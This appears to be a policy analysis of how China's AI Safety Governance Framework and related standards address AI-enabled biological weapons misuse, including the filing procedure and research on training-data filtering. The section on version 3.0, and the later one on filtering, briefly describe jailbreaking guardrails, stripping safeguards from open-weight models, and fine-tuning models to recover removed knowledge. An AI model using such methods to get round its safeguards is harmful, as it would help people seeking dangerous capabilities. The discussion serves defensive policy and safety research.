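# Biological misuse risk in China's AI Safety Governance Framework and AI standards

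## What are China's AI safety documents, and how much force does each have?

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document on the risks of artificial intelligence and ways to reduce them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes most of China's technical standards for AI safety, has published a version every September since 2024. The current version, 3.0, dates from September 2026. The Framework includes help with biological and chemical weapons among its many dangers, so biological misuse risk, the danger that someone uses an AI system to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, is an official concern in China. What a developer must do about this risk depends on the kind of document that covers it, because Chinese regulators enforce some documents and only recommend others.

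### The institutions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator in those fields. It is both a government agency and a Communist Party office. TC260 formally belongs to the national standards agency but works under the CAC's guidance. CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, coordinates the handling of cyber incidents and runs the CAC's website.

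The drafting team has changed with each version. TC260 led the work on 1.0 and gathered comments from across the AI community, according to Geopolitechs' newsletter post *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. CNCERT-CC organised the work on 2.0 under the CAC's guidance and brought in research institutes and companies; Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments. For 3.0, TC260 convened a group that included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Center, according to Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). These lead bodies all work on internet regulation and cybersecurity, and none is a biological or public health institution, although the 3.0 notice also mentions unnamed research institutes and companies.

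### Which documents bind

The table ranks the documents that matter for AI from the most binding to the least.

| Kind of document | Issuer | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law |
| Departmental rule | CAC, usually with other ministries | Binding | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards agencies | Binding | GB 45438-2025, on labels for AI-generated content |
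| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards agencies, from TC260's drafts | Voluntary, but regulators can use it as a yardstick | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services |
| Technical document or practice guide | TC260 | Voluntary | TC260-003 (2024), the forerunner of GB/T 45654-2025 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260 | Guidance | Version 3.0 |

The State Council, China's cabinet, can also issue administrative regulations, which rank between laws and departmental rules. So far the ministries have done most of the rulemaking on AI.

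The documents with the most legal force contain little about AI. The Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added its first article on AI, which took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethical norms and safety oversight. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, notes that it contains no detailed policy or mechanism for doing so. The same amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations of the law to 10 million yuan for an organisation, but they place no specific duty on developers concerning dangerous models.

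Departmental rules are more concrete. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law-firm overview, traces a series that began in 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms and has since covered one application after another. The newest rule it lists covers services that imitate a human personality and converse emotionally with users. Five agencies issued it jointly in April 2026, and it cites the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes as its basis. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, also in this series, bear most directly on chatbots and the large models behind them. They apply to services offered to the public in China, but not to companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. For violations that no statute covers, regulators can issue a warning, demand corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

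TC260 publishes many non-binding documents quickly. For January 2026, Han Kun's *新法规目录* (2026), a monthly list of new rules, includes a finished practice guide on the security functions of AI chips and four draft guides, including general guidance on the safe use of AI applications. TC260 can issue such guides without the approval steps that a national standard needs.

The Framework has no more formal authority than these guides. The CAC's notice on 2.0, which Geopolitechs translates, describes it as a technical document of the committee. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview in CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the Framework is not mandatory. Wen added that a regulator can still measure a company against it, so a company does well to check itself first, and that customers will put more trust in a firm that follows it.

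Sheehan and Singer see a stronger effect. They compare the Framework with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, and expect China's system to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. They point to how quickly work on standards followed each version. Four months after 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The labelling case is weaker evidence than it seems, because the CAC had already required labels in its own rules before the Framework existed. It doesn't show whether standards would follow as quickly for items without such a rule, which may include weapons knowledge.

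### How filing gives a voluntary standard force

In China, public generative AI services submit a safety assessment to the regulator through a procedure called filing. The Interim Measures require filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes the well-known public chatbots. Providers apply through the CAC's local office, and the CAC publishes the names of services that complete the procedure. An application that only calls a filed model through an API goes through a lighter step, registration with the local office. In both cases, the provider must show users which model it uses and the regulator's listing number.

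The Interim Measures require an assessment but do not describe the test. In February 2024, TC260 published TC260-003, a technical document with checks on training data and on a model's answers, and told providers to assess themselves against it and submit the report when they filed. GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard, took over that role in November 2025. Compliance is formally voluntary, but the regulator uses the standard to judge assessments, so a provider that disregards it risks failing to complete filing. Without filing, the provider cannot lawfully offer the service to the public.

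By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing procedure and another 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Ten months earlier the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). More than a thousand services therefore have to address any risk that TC260 writes into the filing standard, whereas companies can choose whether to address a risk that appears only in the Framework.

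Filing has limits as a safety check. It applies to services, so a developer that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house has nothing to file. Publishing an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, also seems to fall outside the procedure if the developer runs no public service in China, though the leading Chinese developers of such models do run one. The procedure's legal rank is also modest. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, interviewed in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), recommended moving filing and safety assessment from departmental rules into higher law to give them more authority.

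Li Yangchun and Wang Zhiwei, who worked on version 3.0, want to add to the testing. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a combination of company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang, of the CAC's data and technology centre, conceded there that routine professional testing is still missing in places. Wang's examples were contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails, and did not include biological knowledge.

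### From 2024 to the latest steps

China still has no single national law on AI. In May 2026 the State Council committed in its legislative plan for the year to speeding up comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress was more cautious in its own plan the same day, which called for research and drafting, with deliberation if circumstances allowed. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised in July and again in November to accelerate the law. In November its official Wang Ruomeng spoke of "foundational" and comprehensive legislation, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). None of these plans or announcements set a date for a public draft.

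| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | TC260 issues TC260-003, the first detailed test for filing |
| 9 September 2024 | TC260 releases Framework 1.0 |
| January 2025 | TC260 releases a draft plan of AI safety standards |
| 1 September 2025 | The mandatory labelling standard takes effect |
| 15 September 2025 | TC260 and CNCERT-CC release Framework 2.0 |
| 1 November 2025 | GB/T 45654-2025 takes effect |
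| 1 January 2026 | The amended Cybersecurity Law takes effect |
| 11 May 2026 | The State Council and the Standing Committee publish plans that include AI legislation |
| 15 July 2026 | The rules on human-like AI services take effect |
| 14 September 2026 | TC260 releases Framework 3.0 |
| 3 November 2026 | The planning agency repeats that it will speed up a comprehensive AI law |
| 6 November 2026 | The Standing Committee ratifies the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization |

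Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports the last step along with that day's other votes. This step concerns diplomacy more than domestic rules, but version 3.0 of the Framework names the new organisation as a platform for international cooperation on AI safety.

### Terms that cause confusion

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what other available tools would give. A chatbot that repeats a textbook may display alarming knowledge and still provide almost no uplift, because the user could have read the textbook. Dual-use knowledge or equipment has both peaceful and harmful uses. Much of biology is dual-use because vaccine researchers need to understand how a pathogen causes disease, and someone with hostile aims could want the same understanding.

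Western governments and laboratories usually group biological weapons under CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The Chinese texts instead list nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and do not name radiological weapons, such as bombs that scatter radioactive material. English-language accounts tend to confuse the two groupings. Sheehan and Singer, for example, write "CBRN" in describing 2.0, although the passage they quote from it uses the Chinese list. The difference matters little for biological weapons, which are in both groupings. A bigger difficulty is that a measure covering the whole group may contain nothing specific to biology.

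The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" (protection from accidents and unintended harm) and "security" (protection from hostile acts). The cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates it as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name, while China Daily (2024) called version 1.0 a framework on AI "security". *Anquan* also covers more than the English terms suggest. The *anquan* risks in 3.0 include a model's invented answers, leaks of personal data and foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips. The word also covers control of politically sensitive content, which Sheehan and Singer identify as the main driver of China's binding AI rules. A reader who takes "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophes will therefore expect a Chinese safety standard to cover weapons more than its title implies.

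A general-purpose AI model could help someone pursue biological weapons by gathering and explaining specialist knowledge they lack the training to find. It could also help them work out why a procedure failed, which a novice would otherwise need an experienced colleague to do. Specialised design tools, which learn from biological data and propose new molecules or sequences, probably help trained scientists more than beginners. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Tsinghua University report, 鲁, 肖 and colleagues (2026) start from a similar concern that frontier models are changing how people acquire expertise and that terrorist or criminal groups could exploit the change. But a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which a model cannot supply. The uplift from current systems therefore has to be measured, and it can change with each generation of models.

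## What do the three versions of the Framework say about biological weapons?

Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the Framework each cover nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons together in a single short item. The item in 1.0 is about AI helping people without expertise make and use such weapons. In 2.0, the stated concern is that knowledge of these weapons will slip out of control and reach terrorists. Neither item explains how these risks apply to pathogens specifically. The main additions in 3.0 concern AI agents, robots and cyberattacks.

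### Version 1.0: help for people without expertise

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides AI risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its application. Item 3.2.2(c), which covers weapons, is one of the application risks grouped as "real-world risks". TC260's own English translation titles it "Risks of misuse of dual-use items and technologies". The item states that improper use or abuse of AI can seriously endanger national security, economic security and public health security, and it gives two examples. In the first, AI greatly reduces the ability non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" the listed weapons. In the second, AI designs cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities and can attack a wide range of targets.

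For biological weapons, the four verbs cover most of the path from an idea to an attack. A person could design an agent by choosing or altering a pathogen, synthesize it in a laboratory or acquire it ready-made, and then release it. The Framework applies the same verbs to every weapon on its list, although "synthesize" does not fit missiles. It also does not distinguish between chatbots that explain biology and specialised tools that propose new proteins, which would help different people at different steps.

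The word "non-experts" narrows the item considerably. It covers novices, who probably gain the most from a chatbot. A trained microbiologist who uses a design tool to make a pathogen more dangerous falls outside the example, though perhaps not outside the heading.

The example is also a claim about uplift, but TC260 gave no baseline and no measure of "greatly". A developer could not tell from the example whether a model counts as a danger if it repeats a textbook account of anthrax, or only if it helps a beginner complete a step they would otherwise have failed.

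TC260 lists terrorism separately from weapons, in item 3.2.2(b) on illegal and criminal activities, together with violence, gambling and drugs. That item covers teaching criminal techniques and making tools for crime, so it could apply to a model that coaches someone planning a poisoning. The weapons item names no motive. Its phrase "improper use or abuse" seems wide enough to include careless amateurs as well as hostile ones, which matters for biology because an accident with a dangerous pathogen could do as much harm as an attack.

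### Where the wording came from

Much of the item in 1.0 matches Executive Order 14110 on AI, which US President Biden signed in October 2023. The order defined "dual-use foundation models" as powerful general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. Its examples of such tasks included lowering the barrier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons, and enabling offensive cyber operations by automatically discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets.

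TC260 published 1.0 a little over ten months later. Its weapons item has the same three kinds of harm as the order's definition, the same reference to non-experts, the same four verbs in the same sequence and the same pairing with automated cyberattacks. None of the published accounts of 1.0 mentions the order as a source, so the borrowing is an inference, but so many matches are unlikely to be chance. Borrowing would also explain why biological and cyber weapons share an item, since they have little in common technically but were neighbouring examples in the order's definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after 1.0 was published.

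The drafters did replace CBRN with the stock Chinese abbreviation 核生化导, which has one character for each kind of weapon and includes missiles. Missiles are an odd fit for a list about what AI might teach a novice. A missile is a way of delivering a weapon, and a group without state backing would struggle to build one that could carry a warhead far, whatever advice it had.

The inclusion of missiles makes more sense if the list comes from non-proliferation, the effort to stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading to more states and groups. Non-proliferation rules cover delivery systems as well as the weapons they carry. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "and their means of delivery" from non-state actors. Like the Chinese list, the resolution does not name radiological weapons. China's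 export controls also cover delivery systems. In 2002 the government issued one set of regulations on missile-related exports and another on dual-use biological agents and equipment.

Other phrases in 1.0 fit this origin. "Dual-use items and technologies" is the standard term in Chinese export licensing. In the American order, "dual-use" describes the AI model itself, but the Chinese heading sounds like a category of controlled goods. One of TC260's countermeasures is better tracing of the "end use" of AI systems, to keep them out of weapons manufacture. Export officials use that term for what a buyer will really do with a product. The sentence on end use also counts missiles among weapons of mass destruction, and another countermeasure requires companies that supply models abroad to comply with export controls.

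The drafters therefore probably adapted an American sentence and inserted a weapons list that Chinese officials already used for export control, though no official source confirms this. They may also have given the list little thought, since 核生化导 ("nuclear, biological, chemical and missile") is the short phrase that Chinese security officials would naturally use for the worst weapons. In either case, the mention of missiles is not evidence of what TC260 thinks AI can do.

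China's arms control white paper flagged risks involving AI and dual-use chemicals. It did not address other ways AI could contribute to CBRN misuse, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. If non-proliferation officials had supplied the Framework's concern about AI and biology as well as its vocabulary, their own publications should show that concern. The omission fits better with cybersecurity drafters borrowing terms from non-proliferation than with non-proliferation officials leading the work.

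### Version 2.0: knowledge out of control

A year later TC260 rewrote the item. Sheehan and Singer quote the new heading as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The heading no longer mentions "dual-use items and technologies" or cyber weapons. The fullest English account of the explanation beneath it is in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article by Jiang (2025).

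The explanation gives a cause, which 1.0 did not. Developers train AI models on broad collections of text, which may include foundational knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons even if the developer did not seek it out. A collection large enough to teach a model general science will contain microbiology textbooks, papers on how diseases spread and histories of past weapons programmes, and the model learns some of this during training.

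The item also names retrieval-augmented generation as a cause. In such a system, software searches a collection of documents, or the web, when a user asks a question and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model answers from these passages, so it can explain a document that was never in its training data. A developer who removed every sensitive paper from the training set would still have to decide what the search tool may fetch.

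According to Sheehan and Singer, Beijing had perhaps never conceded in such detail that training a modern model "inevitably" brings in dual-use knowledge. They seem right about the detail, but "inevitably" is stronger than the text as Jiang reports it, which says the datasets "may include" such knowledge. If its inclusion is only possible, filtering the data could still be enough, but if it is unavoidable, developers have to rely on safeguards that work on the finished model.

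Both causes concern where the knowledge comes from, not how well a model reasons. This is a little surprising, because the preface to 2.0 lists high-performance reasoning models, along with small, efficient open-source models, among the breakthroughs that prompted the revision. For biology, reasoning may matter more than knowledge, because a model needs it to help a novice whose experiment has failed. The word "capabilities" in the heading could include such help. But in the passage Jiang quotes, capability seems to follow from knowledge, because users acquire know-how and then "even" design, manufacture, synthesize and use the weapons. The passage doesn't explain how they get from one to the other, which is the hard part for biological weapons.

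TC260 also replaced the non-experts in 1.0 with extremists and terrorists in 2.0, defining the dangerous user by motive instead of skill. The new example covers a trained scientist with extremist aims, whom the 1.0 example left out, but no longer covers a curious amateur who makes something dangerous by mistake. Neither version mentions states, although governments ran the large biological weapons programmes of the twentieth century and would have the laboratories to use advanced design tools.

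The focus on terrorists matches a wider discussion among Chinese security scholars. The Tsinghua report by 鲁, 肖 and colleagues was published six months after 2.0. It grew out of talks in Munich in February 2026 with the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. One chapter covers terrorists misusing highly capable language models, and another covers whether China and the United States can contain misuse by non-state actors. The non-state actors in the report include transnational criminal groups as well as terrorists, a broader set than in 2.0.

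Version 2.0 also describes a different harm. In 1.0 the harm was damage to national, economic and public health security. Jiang quotes 2.0 as warning of "undermining existing control regimes" and of greater risks to peace and security in all regions. The quoted passage does not mention public health, the harm most closely tied to biology, but this is weak evidence of a changed view about disease. If the three harms in 1.0 came from the American order, they would have disappeared when TC260 replaced the borrowed sentence.

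TC260 did not specify which control regimes it meant. They could include the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, as well as export controls and domestic rules on who may handle dangerous pathogens. Most such rules govern materials, equipment and facilities. Someone who has learned from a chatbot how to grow a pathogen still has to obtain it, and the controls on obtaining it work as well as they did before. The claim that AI undermines control regimes is therefore stronger where people lacked knowledge than where they lacked materials.

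English readers can easily misread "loss of control" in the weapons item, where it means that authorities lose control over knowledge they used to restrict. Elsewhere in 2.0, and in most writing on AI safety, it refers to AI systems that escape human direction. The two dangers have different causes and call for different safeguards, although commentators often group them as extreme risks. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, whom Sheehan and Singer cite, treats them together as one of the most important updates in 2.0.

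Some details of the 2.0 wording depend on the translation. Jiang's English differs from the official English that Sheehan and Singer quote, and the passage in Jiang's article omits missiles, though the heading includes them. Both accounts include the heading, the named users and the role of retrieval. Other details, such as the addition of "manufacture" to the verbs of 1.0, come only from Jiang's version.

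### The separate ethics risk on biology and genetics

Version 2.0 also mentions biology in a passage unrelated to weapons. As AI makes biological information more widely accessible, TC260 expected new problems of scientific ethics in sensitive fields such as biology and genetics. Sheehan and Singer discuss this among the broader social risks of AI, next to emotional dependence on chatbots. It fits the new category of "derivative" risks. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes these in its summary, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, as the wider effects of large-scale AI adoption on society and the environment.

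Both passages start from the fact that AI spreads biological knowledge to more people. The weapons item concerns terrorists, while the ethics risk concerns people who do research they should not do, or who do research without the usual training and oversight. Experiments on human genes are one example.

Many biological dangers fit neither the weapons item nor "scientific ethics" well. For example, a researcher with no hostile intent might use a model to plan an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily, without adequate containment. The weapons item does not fit because the researcher is not a terrorist. "Scientific ethics" formally applies but sounds too mild for an experiment that could start an epidemic. The looser phrase in version 1.0, "improper use or abuse", covered the case better.

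### Version 3.0: agents, robots and cyberattacks

According to Xinhua's release notice, 3.0 updates the risk classification but keeps the core logic of the earlier versions, which runs from classifying risks to technical responses and then to wider governance. In an interview for China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng said 3.0 pays closer attention to agents and to "embodied" AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, because large models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Weapons do not come up in the interview.

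In the preface to 3.0, TC260 singles out automated cyberattacks, the spread of risks from cyberspace to the physical world, and AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. The preface does not mention biological weapons. Weapons are also absent from the inherent risks in section 2.1 and from the first three groups in section 2.2, which cover agents (2.2.1), embodied AI (2.2.2) and the impact on cybersecurity (2.2.3).

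TC260 may not have dropped the subject. Section 2 of 3.0 defines three categories of risk. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology. Application risks arise when people misuse or abuse AI or use it maliciously. Derivative risks are effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. (The official English contents list translates the same Chinese word as both "secondary" and "derivative".) Under these definitions, a terrorist using a model to pursue a pathogen is an application risk, as in 1.0, and section 2.2 continues for several pages after the cybersecurity group.

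Some of the general principles in 3.0 are broad enough to include biological weapons. TC260 committed to studying common guidelines for "catastrophic risks" from AI. It also promised timely measures against dangers to human survival and development. The matching sentence in 1.0 covered only threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. A principle on keeping AI under human control also calls for preventing abuse and malicious use. None of these passages mentions pathogens, and a developer could agree with all of them without changing how its model answers virology questions.

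Several inherent risks matter more in practice, because they describe how a determined user could get dangerous help from a model that normally refuses. Attackers can write inputs that get a model past its guardrails to produce illegal information. Users of open-source models may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot push a repair to every copy. Another item covers knowledge from the training data that stays hidden in a model's parameters and can leak out under manipulation. The weapons item in 2.0 describes a similar mechanism, but the harm here is the leaking of data and personal information.

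The agent risks match biological misuse less well. Section 2.2.1 lists problems with an agent's identity and permissions, its planning, the tools it calls and its memory. In nearly all of them the agent goes wrong, such as when someone hijacks its credentials, poisons its tools or corrupts its memory. But if a person asked an agent to search the literature, plan experiments and order supplies for a weapon, the agent would be working as its user intended. Version 3.0 also has a new appendix on managing agent risks, which is nine pages long in Chinese. If it follows the same four headings, it will do more to protect users from faulty agents than to protect the public from people who misuse them.

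Version 3.0 is most specific about misuse when it covers cyberattacks. Version 1.0 gave them one short item among its cyberspace risks and mentioned cyber weapons again, alongside biological ones, in its weapons item. Version 3.0 gives them a group with three items and a box on recent tests in which models carried out attacks autonomously. According to the first item, on the spread of attack capability, AI sharply lowers the technical threshold, so an attacker can run a complex operation by giving instructions in ordinary language, and could even build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on. This group shows how much detail TC260 can supply about a danger within its expertise. Separating cyber weapons from biological ones is also sensible, since an agent can complete a cyberattack entirely on computers while a biological attack still needs a laboratory.

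Official comments on 3.0 add little about biology. On 15 September 2026, the day after the release, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk that AI might be used to make biological weapons. According to *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026), from the Shanghai financial news outlet Yicai, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China attached great importance to the inherent and derivative risks of AI and worked to prevent abuse and malicious use. He pointed to the new Framework as evidence but did not mention biology. His answer suggests that the ministry thinks 3.0 covers the danger, but he did not say how large the danger is.

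Four days before the release, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in a headline that China's AI regulator had already flagged "loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". AIxBio risks are those that arise where AI and biology meet.

### The three versions compared

The table sets out the weapons item in 1.0 and 2.0. For 3.0 it gives the general wording that also applies to biological misuse.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
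|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Misuse of dual-use items and technologies | Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of the listed weapons | No weapons heading among the inherent, agent, embodied AI or cybersecurity risks |
| Actor | Non-experts | Extremists and terrorists | Anyone who misuses AI or attacks a model |
| Mechanism | AI reduces the ability needed to design, synthesize, acquire and use weapons | Training data and retrieval tools supply weapons knowledge | Users get past guardrails or strip them from open-source models |
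| Harm | Damage to national, economic and public health security | Weaker control regimes, and greater risks to peace and security in all regions | "Catastrophic risks" and dangers to human survival and development |
| Place in the classification | Application risks, real-world group | Real-world threats, apart from the derivative risks | General principles and inherent risks; deliberate misuse counts as an application risk |
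| Cyber weapons | In the same item | Not in the heading | In a separate group |

### Did the idea change?

On a quick reading, TC260's main worry shifted between 1.0 and 2.0 from AI lowering the barrier for novices to the spread of knowledge. The new heading, actors, causes and harm support this reading. The remark about control regimes also brings the item closer to non-proliferation, which aims to keep dangerous things from spreading.

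Other evidence suggests a smaller change. In the countermeasures in 1.0, TC260 already told developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training sets, which makes sense only if the drafters thought that models pick up dangerous knowledge from their data. In 2.0 they moved this assumption into the description of the risk. They also kept the concern about ability, since the outcome described in 2.0 is still that people who could not make and use these weapons become able to do so.

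The cyberattack group in 3.0 supports the same reading, since TC260 says in a single item there that AI lowers the threshold and that attack capability spreads. The Chinese word for "spread", 扩散, also appears in the Chinese term for non-proliferation. The drafters evidently saw the lower threshold and the spread as compatible ideas. Knowledge gets out, the task becomes easier, and more people can attempt it. Each version of the Framework has stressed a different part of that sequence.

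The choice of emphasis still matters because the two ideas call for different evidence. To find out whether AI lowers the barrier, researchers have to measure uplift, for example by giving novices a laboratory task and comparing those who have a model with those who have only the internet. To find out whether dangerous knowledge has spread into a model, testers can inspect its training data or count how many of a list of questions it refuses. These checks take far fewer resources, but they can mislead. A model that answers the questions may still give almost no uplift, and one that refuses every question about weapons may still help a hostile user a great deal by solving ordinary laboratory problems that don't mention weapons.

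This is a bigger problem for biology than for the other fields on the list. Knowledge of how to enrich uranium has few everyday uses, so a developer can withhold much of it without making a model much less useful. But most knowledge of pathogens is dual-use, and a model without it would be of little use to hospitals or vaccine makers. The wording of 2.0 doesn't help a developer separate the dangerous part of that knowledge from the rest. The wording of 1.0 is closer to the question a biologist would ask, because its verbs describe what a person would do. It may also suit agents better, since an agent that designs an experiment or orders materials can help its user without teaching them anything.

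## What does the Framework tell developers to do, and would it work?

Four measures in version 1.0 are relevant to weapons. TC260 asked developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training, limit functions that people could abuse, and track how people use their systems. It also called for the most capable systems to be registered. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 added a scheme for grading risks. Research since 2025 suggests that removing training data can work, but only against what a model knows on its own. Limits on what users can do and tracking of how they use a system both depend on a provider running the model, so they fail once anyone can download it.

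### The four measures and what became of them

The most specific measure is item 4.1.2(c) of 1.0, in which TC260 tells developers to select training data strictly and leave out "sensitive data" on dangerous subjects. Its examples are missiles and the three other kinds of weapon on the Chinese list, biological weapons among them. The item does not define "sensitive", suggest a method for finding such data or name anyone to check the result. TC260 repeated the instruction almost word for word in 2.0, judging by the English that Sheehan and Singer quote. In one of the data risks in 3.0, TC260 attributes some leaks to sensitive information that the model has not "forgotten". This suggests a second method, unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress knowledge a model already has. That item concerns leaks of data and personal information, so applying it to weapons knowledge would be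 an extension.

Under item 4.2.2(a), providers should set limits that fit the user's actual situation, remove features that people might abuse and offer nothing beyond a preset scope. This is easy for a narrow product such as a bank's assistant, which can refuse every question about microbiology without inconveniencing customers. A general chatbot has no such scope, so its provider has to apply the limit answer by answer. In version 2.0, TC260 added emergency controls, "circuit breakers and one-click control", for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer describe these as a response to AI escaping human control, but a provider could also use them to withdraw a model found to give dangerous help with pathogens.

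Item 4.2.2(b) calls for a better ability to trace the end use of AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. Other parts of 1.0 provide some of the means to do this. Service providers should monitor risks in real time, report safety incidents to the authorities and reserve the right in their contracts to cut off users who misuse the service. According to CCTV News, 3.0 promotes "traceability" alongside safety testing and content recognition, but the report doesn't explain what providers should trace. The word may not refer to end use, since the "traceability management system" in 1.0 consists of digital certificates for AI services and labels on their output. Labels of this kind became a mandatory standard. They help a reader recognise AI-generated text but don't show what the reader does with it.

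The last measure, in section 5.1, is addressed more to the authorities than to developers. The authorities should register systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", or that operate in specific sectors, and require safety protection throughout such a system's life. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold. The American order that version 1.0 seems to have borrowed from set reporting thresholds of 10^26 computing operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. China's filing procedure depends on a service's public influence and has no computing threshold.

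### Which measure answers which risk?

A table at the end of Framework 1.0 matches each risk with countermeasures. For the misuse of dual-use items and technologies, the risk that covers biological weapons, the only specific countermeasures are function limits and end-use tracing, the same two listed for gambling and drug crime. TC260 also lists broad governance measures for every application risk, such as graded management, training of specialists and international exchange. The table lists data exclusion against improper or poisoned training data and against data leakage, but not against dual-use misuse.

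The mismatch may only reflect the table's layout, which keeps each chapter's measures with that chapter's risks. TC260 put data exclusion in the chapter on flaws inherent in AI. But because the table pairs the measure with data leakage, "sensitive data" could also mean only confidential material. A model trained on secret files from a weapons laboratory, for example, might reveal them in response to clever prompts. Under this reading, developers would have to remove secrets but could keep a published paper on a dangerous virus. Most AI companies hold no weapons secrets, so they would have to do almost nothing to comply.

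That narrower reading became hard to defend in 2.0, where the weapons item attributes the risk to broad collections of ordinary text. Sheehan and Singer also list data exclusion among the countermeasures for the weapons risk in 2.0. The table in 1.0 is not strong evidence of the drafters' intentions, because its only technical countermeasure for accidents caused by faulty AI in self-driving cars or medical diagnosis is tracing end use to prevent weapons manufacture, which would not address those accidents.

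### Does removing the data remove the ability?

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers usually add safeguards afterwards by training the model to refuse certain requests. This leaves the knowledge in place, and further training can make it accessible again. Data exclusion is meant to keep most of the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

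The most direct test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on filtered text. To filter the text, they flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a trained classifier to judge the flagged documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on questions about weapons-relevant biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

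The researchers then attacked their own models by training them further on text about biological threats, as a hostile person might after downloading one. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of two thousand books. That is more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Collecting that much specialised text would be a serious obstacle for a terrorist group, the user TC260 had in mind in Framework 2.0.

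Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports a smaller effect. Anthropic used a classifier to remove documents with harmful information about CBRN weapons and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score about 25%, so filtering removed a third of the margin above chance, without noticeable damage to other abilities. The unfiltered model was not much better than guessing, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would reduce the accuracy of a model that knows the subject well.

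Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering became more effective as models grew, even though larger models can learn from fewer examples and piece facts together. They filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. However, their models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and a strong reasoning model might use general biology to work out some of what a filter removed.

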